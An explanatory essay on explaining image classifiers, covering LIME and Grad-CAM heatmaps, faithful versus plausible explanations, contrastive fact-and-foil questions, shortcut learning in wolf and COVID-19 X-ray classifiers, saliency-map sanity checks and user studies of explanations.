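# User-centred versus model-faithful explanations of image classifiers

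## What an explanation of an image classifier can explain

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph to one of a fixed list of categories. Two of those categories might be the common goldeneye and Barrow's goldeneye, which are both diving ducks. The males of both have a dark head, a yellow eye and a white patch on the face. The patch is round on the common goldeneye and oval or crescent-shaped on Barrow's, according to All About Birds' *Barrow's Goldeneye Similar Species Comparison*. Birdwatchers call a visible feature like this a field mark. The male common goldeneye also has whiter sides and lacks the black spur that Barrow's has there. eBird's *Barrow's Goldeneye* adds that Barrow's has a steeper forehead, which helps with the females, which are much harder to tell apart because they have no face patch.

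Fine-grained classification means sorting categories that differ only in small details, and neural networks have become good at it. A network learns from labelled photographs by adjusting millions of internal numbers, none of which has a name such as "round patch". Researchers in explainable AI (XAI) try to give reasons for the network's results, and they use the word "explanation" for answers to at least three different questions.

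A network might correctly label a photograph of a male common goldeneye that is swimming away from the camera with its face hidden. Someone who asks why may want to know which parts of the picture the network's output depended on. Those could be the white sides, the outline of the head, or even the ripples on the water if the training photographs of one species all came from the same lake. Someone else may want to know what in the picture supports the label, and the right answer is then the white sides, even if the network relied on something else. A beginner who wants to learn the ducks needs to know how the two species differ, and that answer starts with the face patch, which this photograph does not show.

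Even an accurate network may not use the features that define a class. Soltani, Kaufman and Pazzani, in *User-Centric Enhancements to Explainable AI Algorithms for Image Classification*, show two networks for which the same explanation method marked entirely different areas of the same bird. They attribute such differences to how networks learn. Training finds one sufficient way of separating the classes, so a network can learn to classify birds without using a particular field mark. It can also learn a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data without defining the class. For an experiment in *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) built a classifier that relied on the snow behind wolves.

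Many experiments on this subject use the Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset (CUB), a collection of photographs of 200 bird species. Researchers at the two universities released it in 2010 and enlarged it to 11,788 photographs in 2011. Annotators marked the position of up to 15 body parts in each photograph and recorded 312 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour or bill shape. With these labels, an experimenter can check whether a highlighted region falls on the beak or the background, and can build explanations from words people already use for birds.

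### Class scores and feature maps

Many of the classifiers in these experiments are convolutional neural networks. The first layer of such a network slides a filter, a small grid of numbers, across the photograph and computes how strongly the pixels at each position match it. The results form a feature map, a grid with high values where the match is strong. Each layer has many filters and produces one map for each. Pooling layers shrink the maps by merging neighbouring values, and later layers apply new filters to the maps from earlier ones. Early filters tend to respond to edges and colours, while later filters tend to respond to larger patterns, such as parts of an object. The final layers turn the last maps into one number for each category, called the class score.

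A function named softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. If $y^c$ is the score of class $c$, its probability is

$$p_c = \frac{e^{y^c}}{\sum_k e^{y^k}}$$

where the sum runs over all the classes. With a score of 5 for the common goldeneye, 3 for Barrow's and very low scores for everything else, the probabilities come out at about 0.88 and 0.12. Scores of 15 and 13 would give the same result, because only the differences between scores matter. A duck-shaped body that raises both goldeneye scores by the same amount therefore does nothing to decide between the two species, though it may well decide between a goldeneye and a heron. Whether the body shows up in an explanation depends on which of these numbers the method explains.

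### How LIME and Grad-CAM make a heatmap

A heatmap, also called a saliency map, is an overlay that colours each region of an image by its computed importance to a class score. The simplest way to compute importance is occlusion: cover one patch of the photograph at a time, run the classifier again and record how far the score falls. LIME, the method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced, develops this idea. The letters stand for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, and "model-agnostic" means that the method needs only the classifier's outputs and so works with any classifier. For an image, the steps are these:

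1. Cut the photograph $x$ into segments, which are connected patches of similar pixels. A string of ones and zeros, $z'$, then describes any altered copy: one for a segment left visible, zero for a segment turned grey.
2. Make a large number of altered copies, each with a random selection of segments visible.
3. Run the classifier on each copy $z$ and record the probability $f(z)$ of the class in question.
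4. Give each copy a proximity weight, $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is the distance between the copy and the original and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.
5. Fit a simple additive model, $g(z') = w \cdot z'$, with one number in $w$ for each segment. The fit minimises the weighted error

$$\sum \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2$$

   while allowing at most $K$ segments to have a number other than zero.
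6. Show the segments with positive numbers.

The explanation is "local" because the additive model approximates the classifier only near this one photograph. Limiting the explanation to $K$ segments keeps it short enough to read.

Suppose that the probability of "common goldeneye" is 0.9 in every copy that leaves the face visible and zero in every copy that hides it. The fit gives the face 0.9 and everything else zero, which describes the classifier exactly. Now suppose that the classifier can use either the face or the white sides, so that the probability is 0.9 when at least one of them is visible and zero when both are hidden. No pair of numbers fits this pattern. If the four combinations count equally, the best fit gives the face and the sides 0.6 each. It then predicts 0.6 when one mark is visible and 1.2, an impossible probability, when both are, although the classifier outputs 0.9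 in each case. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a strongly non-linear classifier may have no faithful linear explanation even for images close to the photograph, and they suggest telling the user how well the fit matched. This limitation matters for birds because a species often has several field marks, any one of which is enough to identify it.

Some explanations also can't be expressed in terms of segments. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", which no choice of visible and hidden segments can explain. The goldeneyes present a milder form of this problem. Males of both species have the white patch in nearly the same place, so a heatmap that marks the face may be correct without showing whether the patch should be round or crescent-shaped. Soltani and colleagues note more generally that heatmap methods identify regions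 of interest without indicating why they are interesting.

Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain how Google's Inception network labelled a photograph containing a Labrador and an acoustic guitar. The network's top three labels were electric guitar (0.32), acoustic guitar (0.24) and Labrador (0.21). The segments LIME highlighted for "electric guitar" showed the fretboard, which accounts for the mistake, since both kinds of guitar have one. This explanation is useful for understanding the network, but it would mislead someone learning to tell electric guitars from acoustic ones.

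Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, took another route and used the inside of the network. Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping, to give the method its full name, starts from the feature maps of the last convolutional layer. Positions in those maps still correspond to positions in the photograph, while the patterns are already fairly complex. Write $A^k_{ij}$ for the value of map $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$. The gradient $\partial y^c / \partial A^k_{ij}$ gives the rate at which the score of class $c$ would change with a small increase in that value. Backpropagation, the procedure that also drives training, yields all these gradients in one backward pass. Averaging them over the $Z$ positions in a map gives a single importance weight for the map:

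$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i \sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

The heatmap is the weighted sum of the maps, with every negative value set to zero, an operation that goes by the name of ReLU:

$$L^c_{\text{Grad-CAM}} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\Bigr)$$

Selvaraju and colleagues discard the negative values because they probably belong to other categories in the picture. Without this step, the maps sometimes spread beyond the object. An earlier method, Class Activation Mapping, gave similar maps but worked only for networks with a particular final layer, so other networks had to be rebuilt and retrained first. Grad-CAM requires neither change, and it takes much less computation than methods that run the classifier on many altered copies of the picture.

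Grad-CAM's main weakness with similar species is that its maps are coarse. In VGG, a network used in many of these studies, the last feature maps measure 14 by 14. A photograph of the usual 224 by 224 pixels gets one value per 16-by-16-pixel square, and the whole face patch of a distant duck may fit inside one square. Selvaraju and colleagues therefore multiply the map by the output of Guided Backpropagation, a gradient method that gives fine detail but looks nearly the same for every class. They call the combination Guided Grad-CAM.

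The two methods also explain different numbers. Grad-CAM explains $y^c$, the score for one class before softmax, so a body shape that raises both goldeneye scores can be highlighted in the heatmap for either species. LIME explains a probability, which also depends on the scores of all the other classes, but Barrow's goldeneye gets no weight beyond its score.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

A heatmap that marks the face patch will look right to a birdwatcher whether or not the network used the patch. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausible from faithful explanations of language-processing systems, and image research can use the same terms. An explanation is plausible to the degree that people find it convincing, and faithful to the degree that it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. If the goldeneye network relied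 on ripples in the water, a heatmap of the face would be plausible but unfaithful. A heatmap of the ripples would be faithful, though implausible to a birdwatcher.

Jacovi and Goldberg consider it dangerous to confuse a convincing explanation with a faithful one. In their example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the program's actual reasoning. A convincing but false explanation may be the worst outcome in that case. They also argue that nobody can assess faithfulness by inspection, since a person who already understood the model would need no explanation of it. Labels from human experts don't help either, because they show what a model should do, and wrong predictions need explaining as much as right ones.

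Tests of faithfulness therefore intervene on the input or use models whose workings the experimenter already knows. The usual test for heatmaps is erasure, in which experimenters remove the regions marked as important and check that the prediction changes, or remove the unimportant ones and check that it does not. Selvaraju and colleagues compared heatmaps with occlusion maps over 2,510 images and found a rank correlation of 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM and 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation. Even the higher correlations show only loose agreement. Ribeiro and colleagues trained simple classifiers of book and DVD reviews to use no more than ten words per review, so they knew which words the classifiers used, and LIME recovered more than 90% of those words on average. This result is for simple text models, so it does not measure how faithful LIME is to deep networks that classify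 photographs.

Jacovi and Goldberg identify assumptions behind such tests that researchers seldom state. One is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way, so a method that gives different explanations for two models with identical predictions must be unfaithful. The two bird networks with different heatmaps seem to be such a case, although the natural reading is that each had found a different field mark. That reading is compatible with the assumption if "the same predictions" means the same output for every possible image, because two networks that both do well on ordinary test photographs may still give different outputs when a photograph hides one of the marks. Another assumption, which most heatmaps need, is that the parts of an input contribute independently. The example of the face and the white sides violates this assumption.

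Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation method to have counterexamples, because any explanation shorter than the model loses information. They propose asking how faithful a method is, and for which models and inputs, rather than whether it is faithful.

### Fact and foil

The question "Why is this a common goldeneye?" usually implies a comparison with an unstated alternative. In *Making a Difference*, the philosopher Peter Lipton illustrates this kind of comparison with a famine in India. A drought may explain why India had a famine this year rather than in other years, but it does not explain why India had one when another country with the same drought did not. India's failure to build up food reserves may better explain that difference. Lipton calls what happened the fact and the alternative the foil, and an explanation that works against one foil can fail against another.

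Under Lipton's difference condition, a good answer must cite a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the case of the foil. An invitation from Monash University explains why the philosopher David Lewis went there rather than to Oxford only if Oxford did not invite him too. Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, applied the rule to AI, using the example of an image classifier that labels a picture "crow". A program asked why it is a crow might reasonably highlight the beak, feathers, wings, feet and colour. If the question is why it is a crow and not a magpie, the program should leave out the features that magpies share and point to the differences, such as the magpie's white plumage. This contrastive answer is shorter and addresses what the questioner does not yet know.

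In the goldeneye example, the presence of a white face patch is a good answer when the foil is a mallard, but if the foil is Barrow's goldeneye, which also has a white patch, the explanation must cite the patch's shape. Miller observes that people are more likely to ask "why crow rather than magpie?" than "why crow rather than emu?". *Rethinking Explanations* (2026), which translates the difference condition into formal logic, argues that a contrastive explanation must respect the similarity of fact and foil as well as their difference.

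Miller also distinguishes asking why one photograph got one label rather than another from asking why two photographs got different labels. An example of the second is "Why did the network call this one a crow but that one a magpie?", which compares two birds as the side-by-side plates of a field guide do.

Asking for a contrast leaves open whether the answer should describe the model or the birds. Grad-CAM works for any differentiable output, so one could apply it to the difference $y^a - y^b$ between two class scores. Feature map $k$ would then get the weight $\alpha^a_k - \alpha^b_k$, and a map that raises both scores equally would get zero weight. The heatmap would be contrastive, but it would still describe what one network based its scores on, which might be ripples on the water.

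### Two traditions

Before deep learning, the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s reasoned with rules that specialists had supplied, and could explain a conclusion to users by displaying the rules behind it. Miller notes that MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised doctors on infections, accepted questions of the form "Why didn't you do X?" Such questions in effect let the doctor name the foil. In a system like that, one explanation could largely serve both purposes. The program's rules were also statements about infections in a doctor's own vocabulary, so an accurate report on the program was intelligible to the doctor using it.

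Deep networks have no such rules to display, so researchers turned to heatmaps, which at least show where in the image the evidence lay. The people best placed to use them were those who built the networks. Selvaraju and colleagues hoped the same kind of heatmap could also serve other users, for three purposes. They wrote that explanations should expose failures while a system is weaker than people, help users trust it appropriately once it is about as good, and teach people once it is better.

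Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*, objected that researchers were mostly building explanations for themselves. They examined a 2017 workshop's reading list, which the organisers had compiled from suggestions by researchers in the field. Of the 17 papers on the list that were directly about explainable AI, 11 cited no social science research on how people explain things, and only one derived its algorithm from such research. Of the 14 that had something to evaluate, four used data from studies of human behaviour. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg call this very small sample merely illustrative. They also describe Ribeiro and colleagues as a partial exception, because that team ignored the social science but ran its own experiments with people. Miller (2017), introducing a long survey of the philosophy and psychology of explanation, likewise complained that most work in the field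 relied on researchers' intuition about what a good explanation is.

Soltani and colleagues credit Pat Langley's 2021 article "Explanation in cognitive systems" with distinguishing explanations for developers from explanations for users. In *Expert-Informed, User-Centric Explanations for Machine Learning*, Pazzani, Soltani and colleagues (2022) use the terms developer-centric and user-centric, and argue that heatmaps mostly serve developers. A developer-centred explanation shows the people who build or audit a model how it works or fails, while a user-centred explanation helps the people who use the model's output to understand, learn or make decisions.

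The division by audience only partly matches the division between faithful and plausible explanations. A developer looking for a shortcut the classifier has learned needs faithfulness above all, but a doctor deciding whether to accept a diagnosis is a user and may need it just as much. A student of birds needs statements that are true of birds and does not need an account of the network. Jacovi and Goldberg's follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), lists five uses that people make of explanations: improving one's own understanding, checking the explainer's, correcting the explainer's, locating the part at fault, and justifying or persuading. Plausibility alone serves the last of these, and the paper treats pursuing it in AI as an ethical issue.

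### Four things that experiments measure

Most experiments that test explanations with people measure one of four specific things. The clearest way to tell these apart is by what counts as a correct answer.

| What the experiment measures | What the participant does | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Liking an explanation | Rates explanations or picks a favourite | Nothing; the rating is the result |
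| Learning the classes | Practises with explanations, then sorts new photographs | The true species |
| Judging a prediction | Decides whether to accept the model's label | Whether the label is right |
| Anticipating the model | Says which label the model will give | The model's output, right or wrong |

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) adds utility, meaning help towards a user's goal, as a quality separate from faithfulness and plausibility. In those terms, liking measures plausibility, while learning, judging and anticipating measure utility for three separate goals. None of the four measures faithfulness directly.

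Ratings are the easiest evidence to collect. Soltani and colleagues asked experienced birdwatchers whether they agreed with statements such as "I would recommend using this highlighting to help identify this bird". Agreement rose when the researchers changed how they computed the heatmaps, but the birdwatchers named the species about equally well with either kind. They already knew the birds and were right in roughly 85 to 90% of trials with the standard heatmaps, so they had little room to improve, and the result cannot show what a beginner would have gained. There are other reasons to separate ratings from performance. Miller and colleagues cite a finding by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo that people disproportionately prefer simple explanations to more likely ones. Selvaraju and colleagues thought the pictures from Guided Backpropagation were more attractive than those from an older method,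 Deconvolution, but online workers correctly identified the object represented 44% of the time with Guided Backpropagation and 53% with Deconvolution.

Users can judge predictions well without a true explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier with a deliberately false explainer, which highlights random meaningful words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the highlighted words more convincing, trust the classifier more when it is right, and make better decisions, even though every highlight would be false. They need only a signal that correlates with the model's errors, whatever the signal depicts.

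Asking people to predict the model's output comes closest to a test of faithfulness. In one version, called forward simulation, they see the input and the explanation but have no access to the model. If a network is right 98% of the time, a good birdwatcher can predict nearly all its answers without any explanation, so the informative photographs are those that the network gets wrong. An explanation can also give the answer away. If a heatmap were red whenever the network answered "common goldeneye" and blue whenever it answered "Barrow's goldeneye", people could predict the answer perfectly, whichever regions were coloured. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, make the same objection to a method for language models, where a description can be enough to identify an internal state and still describe it wrongly.

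People can learn to recognise goldeneyes from a printed field guide, without a classifier, so a learner's progress is not evidence that an explanation was faithful to the classifier. A faithful explanation may also fail to help someone learn the categories. Someone who sees that a classifier of wolves and huskies relies on snow can predict that it will label a husky in snow a wolf, and can rightly distrust that label, but will be no better at recognising a wolf in a summer forest.

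## Finding out that a classifier relies on the wrong cue

An explanation designed to look reasonable will tend to leave out a shortcut, because nobody would consider it a good reason for a label. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier of wolves and huskies to rely on a shortcut, to see whether people would notice.

### Snow behind the wolves

The 20 training photographs were chosen by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, taken here from an early layer of the Inception network. On 60 further photographs, it labelled the animal a wolf if there was snow or a light area at the bottom of the picture and a husky otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

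Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning first saw ten photographs with the classifier's labels. Eight labels were right, but a husky in snow was labelled "wolf" and a wolf without snow was labelled "husky". The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered the same questions. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had named snow or the background.

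| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

No comparison group answered twice without seeing explanations, so part of the change may come from a second look at the pictures. The increase from 12 to 25 is still large, and the students who had already named snow had also speculated about other patterns. The conditions made the shortcut easier to find, since there was only one, it filled the background where a heatmap could mark it, and the students knew what a spurious correlation was. A map that outlined the husky's ears and muzzle would have looked more sensible than one that marked the snow, and would have given the students a reason to keep trusting a bad classifier.

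Accuracy figures can also hide such a fault, as the same researchers showed with text. They trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts on atheism from posts on Christianity, and it was right on 94.0% of the test posts. It relied partly on words from the message headers, such as "Posting", which occurred in 22% of the training posts, almost all of them about atheism. A second version, trained after the researchers had removed many such words, scored only 88.6% on the test posts, but on web pages about the two subjects it scored 69.0%, compared with 57.3% for the original. Online workers who saw explanations from both classifiers were good at picking the one that would do better in the real world, although this experiment also had no comparison group that worked without explanations.

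### Markers on chest X-rays

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) found faults in chest X-ray classifiers that nobody had planted. Several groups had reported networks that detected COVID-19 with high accuracy, but many had taken their positive X-rays from one source and their negative ones from another. DeGrave and colleagues built a similar dataset, with positives from a repository of 408 images gathered from scientific publications and websites, and negatives from a collection of 112,120 images from a single American hospital. In such a dataset, any systematic difference between the two sources predicts the label perfectly. Janizek said in an account from the University of Washington's computer science school that this allows a system to "just learn to recognize datasets" without learning anything about the disease (Allen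 School, 2021).

The researchers trained DenseNet-121, a network that some of the published systems had used, and it lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did badly on the first dataset, even though the Spanish positives and negatives came from the same region. Simpler networks had the same problem. A difference in what the labels meant could not explain the drop, because it remained when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease in it.

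To find out what the networks were using, they made heatmaps with a method named Expected Gradients. It compares an X-ray $x$ with reference images $x'$, in this case COVID-negative images from the training data, and gives pixel $i$ the importance

$$\phi_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x',\alpha}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

where $f$ is the network's output and $\alpha$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The formula multiplies the pixel's difference from the reference by the output's sensitivity to that pixel, and averages over many references and many points on the way from reference to image. The maps sometimes marked the lungs. They also frequently marked laterality markers, the letters on an X-ray that tell left from right, whose style differed between the two sources. Other maps marked arrows left over from publication figures, the edges of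 the image, the diaphragm or the outline of the heart. Radiologists do not routinely use any of these to assess COVID-19.

The team also trained generative networks to make negative X-rays resemble positive ones and vice versa. An altered image that changes the classifier's prediction is a counterfactual explanation. The generated images differed from the originals in how cloudy the lungs were, which is a real sign of the disease, but often also in their markers and borders. The networks learned from the two sets of images without using the classifier, so they could only show which differences the classifier could have used.

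DeGrave and colleagues therefore edited X-rays by hand. In one test, they swapped the laterality markers of a positive and a negative image. The predicted log odds of COVID-19, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, fell by 5.63 for the positive image and rose by 13.85 for the negative one. The swap therefore divided the odds by about 280 for the positive image and multiplied them by about a million for the negative one. They repeated the swap with 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the odds as much for the positive image, and only four raised them more for the negative one. In another test, they moved the shoulders of a negative image to the top corners, where shoulders tended to be in the positive images, and the odds rose about 700-fold.

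Testing the networks at other hospitals was enough to show that something was wrong. The heatmaps suggested what it was, and the edits confirmed it. But a test at another hospital will not expose every shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could also recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-rays had passed through the body from front to back or from back to front, at new hospitals. If either is correlated with COVID-19 at both the original and new hospitals, a classifier can use it and keep its accuracy. They concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of the disease. Some faults do not lower accuracy even on new data, and this is the strongest argument for faithful explanations. A map confined to the lungs would have satisfied a radiologist but left out the markers.

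The harm to patients was probably small. Imaging Technology News' *Medical AI models rely on shortcuts* reported evidence that several hospitals had installed one of the faulty models, COVID-Net, but it was unclear whether they used it beyond research. DeGrave thought clinical use of such models was rare or nonexistent. Later work suggests that the problem lay in how people collected the data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used networks that each detect one kind of cue to test whether that cue alone could separate positive from negative X-rays. Sharpness and contrast could do so in COVIDx, an open dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names shortcut learning as a major reason a review one year into the pandemic found no clinically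 viable models.

### Scrambling the weights

A heatmap can expose a shortcut only if it depends on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed that some popular methods produce maps that hardly depend on it. In their main test, they replaced a trained network's weights, the numbers it learned in training, with random ones. The scrambled network can no longer classify anything, so a map that explained the original should change. They scrambled an Inception network in 17 steps, from the output back to the first layer, and compared the map after each step with the original map. In other runs, they scrambled one layer at a time and left the rest intact.

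The paper's example is a photograph of a junco, a small North American sparrow. Maps from Grad-CAM and the plain gradient, which measures how much the class score changes with each pixel, changed once the weights were random. Maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM stayed almost the same however much of the network the researchers randomized. With Integrated Gradients, the method that Expected Gradients extends, the signs of the values were scrambled almost at once, so pixels that had counted for the label could now count against it. The shape of the bird was still visible after several steps of randomization, because the method multiplies the gradient by the picture, which leaves the picture visible even if the gradient is random. Expected Gradients includes a similar multiplication, which is another reason the hand-made edits to the X-rays were worth doing.

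In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on randomly assigned labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new images, because the labels it learned are unrelated to what the images show. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps again differed from those of a properly trained network. The Guided Backpropagation map of a handwritten digit changed somewhat, but it still highlighted most of the digit as evidence for a randomly assigned label.

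The unresponsive maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a classifier. Adebayo and colleagues worked out why this can happen in a network with one small filter. Whether the filter responds at a position depends on the pixels there, and the gradient at a pixel depends on the pattern of responses around it. In a uniform area this pattern is the same everywhere, so the gradient is constant. At an edge the pattern changes and the gradient changes with it, even if the filter is random. They suggest that something similar may hold for deeper networks.

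Such a map looks like a good explanation because edges usually trace the object. A developer with a Guided Backpropagation map of the husky might have seen a crisp drawing of a dog and concluded that the classifier was using the dog. A method that fails the test is therefore unsuitable for finding faults. Guided Grad-CAM also fails it, even though it agreed best with occlusion maps in the earlier comparison by Selvaraju and colleagues, so a single check of faithfulness can settle little.

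Passing the test means much less. A program that used the network's weights to generate random noise would pass, because the noise would change with the weights. Adebayo and colleagues present their tests as a way to reject unsuitable methods, but others have read more into them. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that scrambling changed its maps a great deal, and says this suggests that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". The result shows only that the maps depend on the weights in some way.

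Failing a sanity check may also mean less than it first seemed. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the result depends on the images and the task. A photograph of one bird against a plain sky has little else to highlight, so the maps of a trained and a scrambled network may look alike for that reason alone. The paper instead used pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlighted the object that determined the label, and the maps of an untrained network looked different. On this evidence, the test gives no reason to prefer either method.

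The outcome also depends on how the weights are scrambled and how the maps are compared. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) confirmed that methods which leave the gradients unmodified respond to scrambled weights. It also suggests that scrambling may make a network's output less smooth and its gradients noisier, in which case a map could change simply because it has become noisier. On the structural similarity index, one of several measures Adebayo and colleagues used to compare maps, Grad-CAM's maps remained about as similar to the originals as those of the two methods that failed.

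A map can also become more convincing because the network has changed. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) trained networks to withstand small, deliberately harmful changes to the image and smoothed the networks' feature maps. The resulting heatmaps were cleaner, and 65 participants perceived them as more sufficient and trustworthy. A separate measure of faithfulness showed no loss. But the cleaner maps explain a different classifier, which was right only 66.6% of the time on ImageNette, a set of ordinary photographs, compared with 96.3% for a network with normal training.

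### Whether people can tell what a classifier uses

A faithful explanation does not help an auditor who misreads it. To measure how often that happens, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, created pictures for which they could work out the right answer. The pictures show two imaginary animals made of blocks, Peeky and Stretchy. Peeky has one pair of legs moved inwards, and Stretchy has the same pair moved outwards. A narrow range of leg positions fits either animal. Within that range, the researchers made Stretchies more often red and Peekies more often blue, so that a network could classify them more accurately by using colour. Block shape was also correlated with species, but only where the legs already identified the animal. Background colour and posture were unrelated to species.

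The researchers then changed one attribute at a time and counted how often the network's prediction flipped. Moving the legs flipped it in 41.7% of cases, changing the animal's colour in 7.1%, changing the blocks' shape in 3.9% and changing the background in 2.6%. Changing the background didn't flip predictions in a consistent direction, so "irrelevant" was the correct answer for it.

Each participant saw one of three explanations and judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the network. The simplest was a grid of 50 pictures in five columns, sorted by the network's score from "very certain" for one animal to "very certain" for the other. Another showed concepts, patterns that an algorithm had found inside the network, with example pictures and highlighted regions. The third was a set of counterfactual images. For these the researchers used an invertible network, which turns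 an image $x$ into features $z = \varphi(x)$ and can turn any features back into an image. The class score is $w^\top z + b$, where $w$ and $b$ are learned numbers. Adding a multiple of $w$ to the features raises the score by a known amount, and the image

$$\tilde{x} = \varphi^{-1}(z + \alpha w)$$

shows what the animal looks like after a step of size $\alpha$. A row of such images shows a Peeky gradually turning into a Stretchy.

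Of 240 people who completed the study, the researchers kept 192 and excluded the rest for copied answers or serious misunderstandings. The percentages of correct judgements were:

| Attribute | Sorted grid | Counterfactual images | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 85.9 | 100.0 | 45.8 |
| Animal colour | 59.2 | 82.3 | 32.2 |
| Block shape | 93.0 | 90.3 | 32.2 |
| Background | 95.8 | 79.0 | 18.6 |
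| Posture | 70.4 | 71.0 | 32.2 |
| All five | 80.8 | 84.5 | 32.2 |

Guessing would have given 50%, so the concept explanations were worse than no explanation. Colour, shape and leg position all belong to the same part of the picture, so highlighting that part doesn't distinguish them. The concepts were also only weakly correlated with the network's output, so the result is stronger evidence against this way of finding and displaying concepts than against concepts in general.

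Overall, the difference between the counterfactual images and the plain grid was not statistically significant. The counterfactuals helped people find the colour bias, which is the kind of fault an auditor would look for. Many who missed it had expected a rule without exceptions, and dismissed colour because they could see both blue and red animals of each kind. The counterfactuals also misled some participants about the background, which changed very slightly from image to image. These participants took the change as a sign that the background mattered. The images came from the network's own features, so the change was not a fault in the drawing, but people had no way of knowing how small a change they could ignore.

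The good result for the grid suggests that auditors should begin by looking at many predictions side by side. Sixt and colleagues point out that users, not an explanation method, discovered that Twitter's image-cropping program favoured white people. They also found in pilot studies that people would call a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased. The students in the wolf experiment lost trust when they noticed the snow, but their courses had taught them why it mattered.

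An auditor who knows what a network uses should be able to anticipate its mistakes. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* with 64 people who had a technical background. For each of 14 photographs, participants predicted whether a network would detect the cat or horse in it. To guide them, they saw 12 similar photographs with the network's results (six correct detections, three misses and three false alarms). Half the participants also saw heatmaps for these examples, made with layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the class score among the units of the last layer and passes the shares back, layer by layer, to the pixels. Nobody saw a heatmap for the photograph they were making a prediction about, so the heatmap could not reveal the answer.

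Participants with heatmaps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those without. The difference is just statistically significant ($p = 0.045$) and amounts to less than one photograph in 14. Heatmaps did not make people more confident. Across all groups, participants predicted about 79% of the correct detections but fewer than half of the network's errors. They expected the network to be right in 67.3% of cases. It was right in only 42.9%, because the researchers had deliberately included many errors.

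The heatmaps changed what people noticed. Participants also listed the features they thought the network was sensitive to. With heatmaps, 83.9% of these were things a map can highlight, such as legs, ears or outlines, compared with 54.6% without. Participants with heatmaps mentioned general properties such as colour, contrast and lighting less often, though these may also affect the output. The maps were least useful when the network missed an animal, because there was little evidence to highlight and a map can't mark something that is absent. Someone who sees that the legs mattered in one picture also can't judge how far the score would fall in another where grass hides them.

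Better examples might help with this. Rong, Qian and colleagues (2023), in *I-CEE*, choose them according to what a person already knows. Their system first identifies a number of visual concepts that the network uses. It then estimates from a person's own labels how much that person relies on each concept, and stores the result as a list of numbers $\omega$. With these numbers it can simulate the person's answers. For each training image $x$ with heatmap $e$ and network label $y$, it computes

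$$g_\omega(y \mid x) - g_\omega(y \mid x, e)$$

where $g_\omega$ is the probability that the simulated person gives the network's label. The system shows the images for which this difference is largest, meaning those where seeing the heatmap most lowers the simulated person's confidence in the network's label. The idea comes from research on learning, which found that people learn most from correcting errors they were confident about. The researchers treat low confidence in the network's label as high confidence in a wrong one.

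Rong and colleagues compared tailored examples with Bayesian Teaching, an earlier method that selects the same examples for everyone. One hundred participants, 50 for each method, saw 20 examples with heatmaps and then predicted the network's label for 15 new images. They did this once with German road signs and once with four species of auklet, small seabirds from the CUB dataset. On road signs, tailored examples raised accuracy by 11.5%, a significant difference ($p = 0.007$). On the birds, the two groups did about equally well, although tailored examples had done better in simulations for most numbers of bird images. The researchers point to the six bird photographs that the network misclassified. Participants with tailored examples predicted the network's label correctly for 46.3% of these, compared with 40.3% for the other group. The difference is about a third of a photograph per person,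 and the researchers report no significance test for it.

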